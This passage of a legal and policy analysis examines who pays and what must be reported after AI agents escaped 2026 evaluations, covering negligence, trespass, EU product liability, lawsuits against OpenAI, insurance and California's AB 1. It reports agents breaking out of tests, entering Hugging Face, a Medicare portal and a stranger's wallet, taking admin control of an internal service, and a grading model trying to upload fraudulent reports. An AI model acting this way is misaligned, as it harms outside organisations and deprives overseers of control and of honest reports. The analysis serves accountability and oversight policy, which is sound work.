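Anthropic has the best argument that a deliberate attack on a real company was unforeseeable in early 2026. Its argument about the open connection is weaker, since anyone who runs hacking tests can foresee the risk of connecting one to the internet, and checking the connection takes little effort. For OpenAI, the May warnings matter more than the public record. Because negligence doesn't require intent, a jury could find the Hugging Face attack foreseeable on evidence that would be too weak for a hacking conviction.

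Since late July, every developer has had notice that an agent can attack a third party during a test. Alston & Bird limited its most lenient analysis to cases with "no prior similar incidents" involving the same agent or model. After the disclosures of July to September, hardly any large developer could say it was unaware of such attacks.

### Causation and the agent's own choices

The claimant must also prove that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. OpenAI's estimate about monitoring is useful here too, but a claimant who relies on missing alarms would need to show that the company would have responded properly to one. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the run continue.

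Defendants usually escape liability when an independent and unforeseeable act intervenes between their carelessness and the harm. A developer might argue that the agent's decision to attack was such an act. That argument is weak even without special legislation, because an intervening act does not excuse defendants if the risk of that act is what made their conduct careless. For example, someone who leaves a tiger's cage open is still responsible if the tiger attacks.

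California has also restricted the argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Other defences remain available, so a developer may still produce evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, it may argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act as it did.

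The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, because most states divide responsibility by percentage. A court might assign some responsibility to Modal's customer, which left an access point open to anyone, or to a company that left working passwords in public.

### Losses that are only financial

US courts generally refuse negligence claims for financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The rule exists because one careless act can cost a very large number of people money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents left the area and local businesses lost their customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover the resulting losses from the gas company in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property.

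This rule would defeat a claim by a company that relied on Hugging Face and lost a day's work while the platform repaired its systems. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim because the agents entered and altered its own machines. But it would have to persuade a court that altered software counts as damaged property when the hardware still works.

Courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether the loss of data or software settings counts as physical damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a computer distributor suffered physical damage when a power failure wiped the settings from its machines. Three years later, a federal appeals court in Virginia held that damage to software and data was not damage to tangible property. The Arizona approach makes more sense for an intrusion, because a server that its owner has to wipe and rebuild is unusable in the meantime,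 even if its hardware is intact. A negligence claim based only on copied files would probably fail.

The same rule explains much of the difference from the Tempe case. Herzberg's family had suffered the kind of harm negligence law is meant to compensate, so Uber had good reason to settle quickly. An AI developer facing a claim for investigators' fees and lost sales has reason to wait and contest whether the law covers those losses.

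### Trespass to computers

Trespass to chattels is an old civil claim that protects movable property, and US courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. A claimant must show that the defendant intentionally interfered with the property and thereby harmed it or deprived the owner of its use. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers.

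Hugging Face has much stronger evidence of harm than Intel had, because the agents ran their own code on its machines and it had to rebuild part of its network. The best argument for a claim is that trespass law protects against this kind of harm, and that a company that sends out an agent to pursue a goal has chosen how it enters other people's property.

The best argument against a trespass claim is that OpenAI did not choose to enter the affected systems. Trespass requires that the defendant intend to interfere with the property, or at least be nearly certain that their act will do so. Accidental interference falls under negligence. For example, a driver who loses control and hits a parked car has not committed this kind of trespass. On the published facts, this objection probably succeeds, for much the same reasons that a hacking charge would fail.

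A claim of trespass to chattels fits better where a developer deliberately sends software to someone else's site. Reddit has sued Anthropic on this and other grounds, alleging that the company scraped Reddit users' posts to train Claude. A federal court decided that the state-law claims could proceed in state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ruling concerned whether federal copyright law displaced the claims, not whether Reddit can prove trespass, though intention should be the easier part of its case.

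### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the modern American test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

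The second condition is easy to meet, because few organisations run highly capable hacking agents with their filters off. Those who argue that the first is also met say that containment cannot be made reliable. A developer runs the evaluation because it does not know what the model can do, and the model may find a flaw that even careful engineers did not know about. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. On this view, the company that benefits from the research should pay for the harm its accidents cause, and it will take better precautions if it does. Zick quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls a laboratory test that harms outsiders a "classic externality", a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

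But courts have usually been unwilling to extend the category. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical manufacturer whose toxic cargo leaked from a railway car. The court reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. A developer would argue the same about AI tests, because running the agent on machines with no physical connection to the internet and watching it throughout would leave very little danger.

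The evidence that most helps a claimant prove negligence weakens a strict liability claim. The more clearly a claimant shows that monitoring would have stopped the attack, the harder it is to argue that the activity is dangerous even with reasonable care. A claimant may argue both in the same lawsuit, but negligence is probably the stronger claim. Strict liability would matter most if a developer had taken every precaution a court could require and the agent still escaped. It would also usually require injury to people or damage to property, so claimants could not use it to avoid the rule on financial loss.

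American product liability is a different form of strict liability that covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. It protects bystanders as well as buyers. OpenAI never sold or supplied its research model to anyone, so a product liability claim over that model would probably fail.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The commercially available models involved in the 2026 incidents were all released before then, so the 1985 directive still governs them.

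The revised law expressly treats software as a product, which settles a long dispute over whether the older law did. It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both changes would help someone harmed by an agent, since usually only the developer has a full record of what the agent did.

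However, a manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Under the directive, putting into service means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A claimant could argue that an escaped agent was first used in the EU when it began running on a European company's server. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, has called a similar argument under the AI Act "a bit of a stretch", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An anonymous Commission official took the opposite view, that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Scannell's objection seems at least as strong under the directive, because it is difficult to describe an intrusion that a developer did not know about as its use of a product in the course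 of business.

If the agent runs on a model already on sale, the developer can't argue that the product was never put on the market. It can instead argue that the defect may not have existed in the product it sold, because that product had filters and the version under test did not.

Even a successful claim would help few of the victims of 2026. The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could recover nothing for its investigators, rebuilt machines or lost business. A volunteer who runs a hobby website could claim the cost of restoring pages that an agent had corrupted, but not compensation for the inconvenience.

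The EU's revised product liability rules give businesses no claim of their own, so a company must rely on the ordinary negligence rules of each member state, which differ. French law compensates financial loss caused by fault fairly generally, whereas German law mainly protects listed interests such as property and health. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to businesses, because individuals may still have a product liability claim.

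### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes from a test in California and takes over a company's servers for three days. The company pays $300,000 for an investigation and $700,000 to rebuild its machines. It also loses $600,000 in sales during the outage and $400,000 when customers leave in the following months, for a total loss of $2 million. A court finds the company 20 percent responsible because an employee had left a password in a public file.

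| Route | Main obstacle | Most the company could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the rebuilt machines count as damaged property | Proving carelessness and foreseeability | $1.6 million |
| Negligence, if the loss counts as purely financial | The rule against such claims | Nothing |
| Trespass to chattels | Proving that the developer intended the interference | $2 million |
| Strict liability | Showing that the test was abnormally dangerous | $1.6 million |
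| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Companies cannot claim | Nothing |

Both $1.6 million figures are the full loss less 20 percent for the victim's carelessness. Courts generally do not make that reduction for an intentional wrong, so the trespass figure is higher. The $400,000 from departed customers is the least certain to be recovered under any of these claims. The company would have to prove that those customers left because of the intrusion. Without that $400,000, a negligence award would fall to $1.28 million. A claim under the federal hacking statute could also cover the investigation, the rebuilding and the sales lost in the outage, but only if the company proved intentional access.

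The largest sums depend on proving intent, which victims are least likely to be able to do. Negligence is the realistic claim, but its value can fall from $1.6 million to nothing if a judge decides that a compromised server is not damaged property.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Two lawsuits over the intrusion are before the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither asks for compensation for Hugging Face.

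Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed the earlier lawsuit on 29 September against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) details the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing such access, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". It sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private claimants to challenge unlawful business practices.

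LASST must first show that it has a right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a claimant to have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this argument. The court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer partly because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so OpenAI will probably look closely at what LASST's staff did in those hours.

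The harder issue is knowledge, which the computer crime statute requires. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but removing that defence does not prove that anyone at the company knew about the access. The group therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It cites OpenAI's decisions to disable the filters and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions are good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that someone suspected an attack on Hugging Face and avoided finding out.

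LASST also argues that it is an unfair practice for OpenAI to leave others to bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. This argument may not depend on knowledge. California courts have never settled on a single test of unfairness, which gives LASST room to argue and makes the result hard to predict.

LASST wants injunctions and legal fees, not damages. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. This would add little to existing law, and an accidental escape might not breach the order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push the industry to change how it develops models. That would require a more specific order about testing. Whitmer has also said that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without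 merit".

California's attorney general filed the other suit on 16 November. Besides public nuisance, it alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state does not have to show that it lost money. It is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

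The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $200,000. If it counted each person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. The money would go to public authorities, not to the organisations attacked.

Public nuisance is the less predictable claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion harmed particular companies rather than a right shared by the public. The state would reply by pointing to the number of incidents and affected organisations. The complaint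 alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major laboratory faces. This is not a very strong legal defence, because a company can be negligent even when it follows common industry practice, as a court held in a 1932 case involving a tugboat owner. The argument could still influence a judge deciding how large a penalty is fair.

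### What insurance might cover

Insurance may determine who pays before any court does. Most public comment on these incidents has come from brokers and lawyers, while insurers have said little. Ed Ventham, a broker at Assured Cyber, said most cyber policies already cover AI-related security incidents where a business uses language models in its own systems (Garlick, in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*). He thought cover for increasingly autonomous AI was still developing, and that insurers were not asking the right questions about it.

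For an organisation that an agent attacks, the main danger is that its insurance policy may define an attack too narrowly. Garlick mentions industry concerns that an AI attacker may fall outside existing definitions of a hacker. A policy that covers any unauthorised access should pay, but one that requires a malicious person might not, since no such person was behind OpenAI's agents.

If the company in the worked example had a policy with a $100,000 excess, it might receive $1.5 million for the investigation, the rebuilding and the outage. It would still bear the excess and the $400,000 lost when customers left. The insurer could then usually take over the company's legal claim and sue the developer for what it had paid. A developer may therefore still be sued even if the victim promises not to sue. For example, if an insurer paid Hugging Face before Hugging Face ruled out legal action, the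 insurer might still have a claim against OpenAI.

Insurance cover for the harm a developer does to others is less certain. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that insurers tend to cover AI with some human oversight, but that fully autonomous agents can cause difficulty unless their instructions state what they must not do. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents had a person approving each step, and several had no clear instruction to leave outsiders alone. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

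Zick advises companies to ask whether their insurance policies limit cover for losses caused by AI and whether they cover a breach at someone else's organisation. He also thinks insurers may demand evidence of containment before they renew cover. This could improve testing faster than a lawsuit, because an insurer can impose the requirement before an incident. It would have less effect on the largest developers, which can afford to go without insurance.

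Claimants also have a reason not to allege intentional wrongs such as trespass. Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder caused intentionally, and California law forbids insurers from covering wilful acts. A victim who proves trespass may win a larger judgment than one who proves negligence, and then find that no insurer will pay it. This hardly matters if the defendant is OpenAI, but it could decide whether a victim who sues a small evaluator receives anything.

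## Proposals in the United States: wider reporting, audits and voluntary commitments

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion rely on laws that predate it. OpenAI, California's governor and a leading state legislator have since proposed changes to one of those laws, SB 53, which probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Assembly Bill 1, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours. The main federal development is a set of voluntary commitments.

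### OpenAI's request

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

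OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" improves on SB 53 because it would cover an attack that failed. The definition does not require injury, deception or a billion dollars in damage, so it would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

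However, it would exclude an agent that attacks only its own developer. Agents had taken administrator control of an internal OpenAI service by 5 July, days before they reached Hugging Face, and no third party was involved at that stage. The proposed cybersecurity duty might have required OpenAI to prevent that compromise, but the state might not have learned of it. The request also centres on monitoring, so unless the Legislature added the same events to the list of reportable incidents, a developer could detect one without reporting it.

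### California's review and Assembly Bill 1

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
- independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must file
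- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside body would keep testing
- a wider definition of a critical safety incident that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones.

The last item suggests that the governor's office no longer thought the reporting threshold was adequate, although Cal OES had defended it. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so Newsom could only ask for advice on the definition, but he could speed up work on laws already in force. The order set deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the application rules for verification organisations and 1 December 2027 for work on a separate law regulating AI auditors.

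The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order. They include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

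AB 1 would put much of this into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, comments on its text. The main changes are these:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Test for a large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
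| Deadline for an ordinary report | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |

AB 1 would also lower the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That change alone would not make the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under the categories that require harm, because nobody was hurt. It could matter more for the deception category, which requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, because it is much easier to show that a capable hacking agent might seriously injure one person than that it might injure 50. The more direct solution is the bill's separate expansion of reportable incidents, which Bauer-Kahan says covers the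 events of the summer.

If the 24-hour deadline had started when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, its report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due on 21 July, two weeks before the deadline under California's current law. OpenAI told the public that day anyway. The shorter deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI knew about for at least 29 days before it told Australia.

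The embedded evaluators might matter more than the deadline. METR could examine OpenAI only after the company invited it in, and only on agreed terms. An evaluator already embedded at the company might notice a warning that staff had dismissed, depending on its access and whether it could tell the state what it found. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, which would remove one reason for them to be lenient with a client.

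The Legislature can start considering Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, in January. The attorney general and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, support the bill, but its wording may well change before a vote. It is one of 21 AI measures that members introduced on the first day of the session. Another, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

### Would stricter rules favour large companies?

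Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suspects OpenAI's request may help the company keep its lead. OpenAI has said its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to its research. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can absorb those costs more easily than a smaller competitor.

This objection is reasonable against a monitoring duty that applies to everyone, but much weaker against a duty to report. A short notice takes little work, and few small companies train models with 10²⁵ operations. AB 1 also reserves its strictest requirements for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Mowshowitz argues that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since its main restrictions fall on them. The objection is stronger against the state agency's proposal for standards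 that bind all AI companies, unless those standards vary with a company's size or the danger of its models.

OpenAI's motives are a poor guide to the merits of what it proposes, because a rule can serve the public and also suit the company that asked for it. Legislators can reduce the risk of favouritism by checking whether each duty costs small developers more than the danger from their models justifies.

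### Reporting what the government does not already know

Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Under their approach, loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could also be required without either.

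This would cover many near misses, events inside a company's own network, and models that the public cannot use. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to run their most capable models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so rules that depend on release would leave the government studying older and weaker models.

Deciding what counts as unexpected is difficult. A developer could avoid a report by saying that it had foreseen the behaviour, and OpenAI could then use its internal knowledge of its agents' habits to justify not reporting. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency the power to make rules, so that it could define reportable events more precisely, add new kinds, and drop others once they were well understood. The agency would also need investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every question that a new kind of incident will raise.

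Arnold and Llerena also want fuller reports that explain, for example, how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had and what would change before testing resumed. A developer can rarely supply all this within a day. For most incidents, they would accept slower or periodic reporting, with a simple notice first if the matter is urgent. AB 1's 24-hour deadline is compatible with this only if the first report can be short and incomplete.

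Finally, they want states to share reports with close allies and with federal bodies, which have more expertise in national security. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. They also say the government should, where appropriate, warn companies that may have the same weakness. A report that California kept confidential would not help any of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered.

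### The costs of a lower threshold

A wider definition would produce more reports, perhaps far more. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI incidents followed that pattern, an agency could miss an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones.

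The agency would therefore have to sort the reports it received. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat this as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, also advises the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict if every report gets the same attention, but much less if the law separates urgent cases from routine ones when companies file them.

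Vague definitions can lead to too few reports. Wei and Heim describe state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. SB 53's deception category gives developers similar room to decide that an awkward event does not have to be reported.

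Detailed reports can also expose secrets. An account of how an agent escaped might help a competitor, or an attacker if the weakness has not been fixed. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, but the wider sharing that Arnold and Llerena propose would increase the number of people who could leak them. The state could warn those at risk about the weakness and share details of the model with a smaller group.

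The most serious objection is that a wider definition would give companies another reason not to search their records for incidents. Wei and Heim add that companies may keep fewer records if they fear litigation. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would protect a developer that finds a near miss, but it would be a bad rule for an intrusion with an identifiable victim.

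Aviation gives stronger protection to people who report safety problems. Pilots and others can send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and already share little technical information.

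A reporting duty and OpenAI's own proposal to require monitoring would work better together than either would alone. If developers only had to report incidents, they could avoid reports by choosing not to look. Required monitoring would prevent that, but the government would remain uninformed unless developers also had to report what they found.

### A low threshold in practice: crashes of self-driving cars

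The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run a crash-reporting system with a low threshold since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems, including prototypes. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that the agency originally wanted reports of even minor crashes because consumers could not buy these vehicles, which were typically on the road for testing or limited commercial service. NHTSA thus wanted more reporting because the vehicles were experimental, whereas the EU AI Act treats a model's experimental status as a reason for exemption.

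NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the present crash-reporting rules for automated driving systems. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was engaged at the time of the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company receives notice |
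| Other property damage, if the company expects it to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | The 15th of the following month |

NHTSA defined a crash broadly and objectively so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. A company has notice when it receives information from any source, including a test report or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. This notice rule avoids much of the argument over when OpenAI "discovered" an incident. A company must send an update if it learns something materially new.

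The agency has also changed the rules three times without new legislation, because federal law lets it demand reports by order. In 2025 it stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, including many in which another driver hit a stationary automated vehicle, because those reports rarely helped its investigations. Arnold and Llerena want this kind of adjustment for AI, but Cal OES has no general power to change the incident definition.

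NHTSA says it has reviewed thousands of reports, and that those on driver-assistance systems have informed many investigations. It estimates that reporting takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. In May it asked to have its approval to collect the reports reinstated for three years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

The published crash data do not show whose cars are safer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better recording equipment may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies also do not have to state how far their vehicles have travelled. AI incident reports would need a similar measure of use, such as the number of runs. Anthropic's initial review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, while AISI found ten affected runs out of 122, and the counts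 alone would hide almost all of that difference.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives but lets companies request confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written account of the crash. Withholding these items protects trade secrets but can remove the most informative part of a report.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer must report whenever its agent enters or changes an outsider's live system without permission. A closed test track would correspond to a working sandbox. The three proposals would treat the main OpenAI incidents differently:

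| Incident | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's approach | A rule like the crash order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's internal service | No | Yes | No |
| Agents flood DseWiki with posts | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Agent spends money from a stranger's wallet | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

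A rule like the crash order would be the easiest to apply because the developer would not need to assess catastrophic risk or a model's purposes. With a five-day deadline from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 17 August, 24 days before it did. But if the rule treated the intrusion as minor and allowed a monthly report, the deadline would have been 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. The five-day deadline should therefore probably apply to any unauthorised entry, at least until the victim confirms that it was harmless.

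The rule's main defect is that it would not require a report of the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, the clearest warning before the Hugging Face incident. NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. That is easier to defend for cars, because a regulator can learn from many minor crashes before a fatal one. For AI, the law could require reports of one specific kind of near miss, such as an agent gaining administrator control of its developer's own systems, without requiring a report each time a model tries something forbidden and fails.

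### Federal cyber rules and bills in Congress

Wei and Heim count at least 45 existing federal rules on reporting cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. The two broadest are poorly suited to cases where an AI system escapes testing and affects live systems, because they concern attacks on the reporting company's own systems.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for critical infrastructure companies covered by its implementing rules to report incidents within 72 hours. The company that experiences the incident must report it, so only Hugging Face, if anyone, could have had a duty to report the July intrusion. OpenAI might have to report its agents' takeover of its own network if the rules covered the company and the incident was substantial enough. The Act would then cover the internal compromise, which the crash-style rule misses, but would not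 require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

Securities rules require listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Google and Meta are listed, but the rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and information. An intrusion into a small outside organization's server is also unlikely to matter much to their investors.

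Members of Congress have mostly asked questions so far. Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta asking it to explain how it authorised its tests, but a letter from one senator, unlike a committee subpoena, cannot compel an answer. The Hawley and Murphy bill would make developers liable for their agents' hacking, which is different from requiring them to report it.

A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act could override some of California's measures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft has not been formally introduced. AB 1's embedded evaluators and mandatory risk assessments look like regulation of development. A duty to report an intrusion looks less like it, since it applies after the event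 and does not tell a company how to build a model, but developers could argue that the override covers reports about training runs.

Congress could avoid a gap by including its own reporting duty in any law that overrides the state duty. SB 53 already lets Cal OES recognise equivalent or stricter federal reporting standards, so that a developer can meet the state duty by following them. Outsiders would be worst off if a federal law removed the state duty without replacing it.

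### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

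These three commitments are voluntary, and none concerns reporting an incident to the government or to a victim. An auditor might discover an unreported intrusion while checking a company's controls, but the terms of its appointment would determine what happens next. If the company can keep the findings confidential, an audit may improve its security without anyone outside learning what went wrong. Illinois will make audits compulsory from 2028.

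A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a company falsely tells the public that it has an independent auditor, federal or state authorities could bring a claim for deceptive business practices. Someone suing for negligence could also use the control standards to help show what careful developers do. These risks would not apply in the same way to a company that never signed or that withdrew openly.

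### What OpenAI's 19 published cases reveal

OpenAI's list of 19 incidents, which it had published by mid-October, is the best evidence of what voluntary disclosure can achieve. It includes events that no American statute clearly required the company to report, such as the cryptocurrency payment and the grading model that tried to upload fraudulent reports. Some entries quote the models' reasoning, which SB 53 does not require in a report. Legislators can test a proposed definition against these incidents.

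The list is much less useful as a warning system, because OpenAI disclosed most of the incidents months after they happened, and outsiders revealed two of the most important ones before it did. The deadlines OpenAI set itself in September should shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but they will not help with incidents the company is slow to notice, such as the wallet payment.

Outsiders also cannot tell how complete the list is. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by late September. One incident can affect many organisations, and the state may be counting events that OpenAI considers trivial, so these figures do not prove that OpenAI has hidden dozens of serious cases. But only OpenAI has the records needed to reconcile the numbers, and it chose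 which cases to publish.

Google decided it did not need to tell the public about Gemini's intrusions, while Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. A company that discloses more looks more dangerous than one that discloses less, even if their models behave the same way. Requiring all developers to disclose by law would remove that disadvantage.
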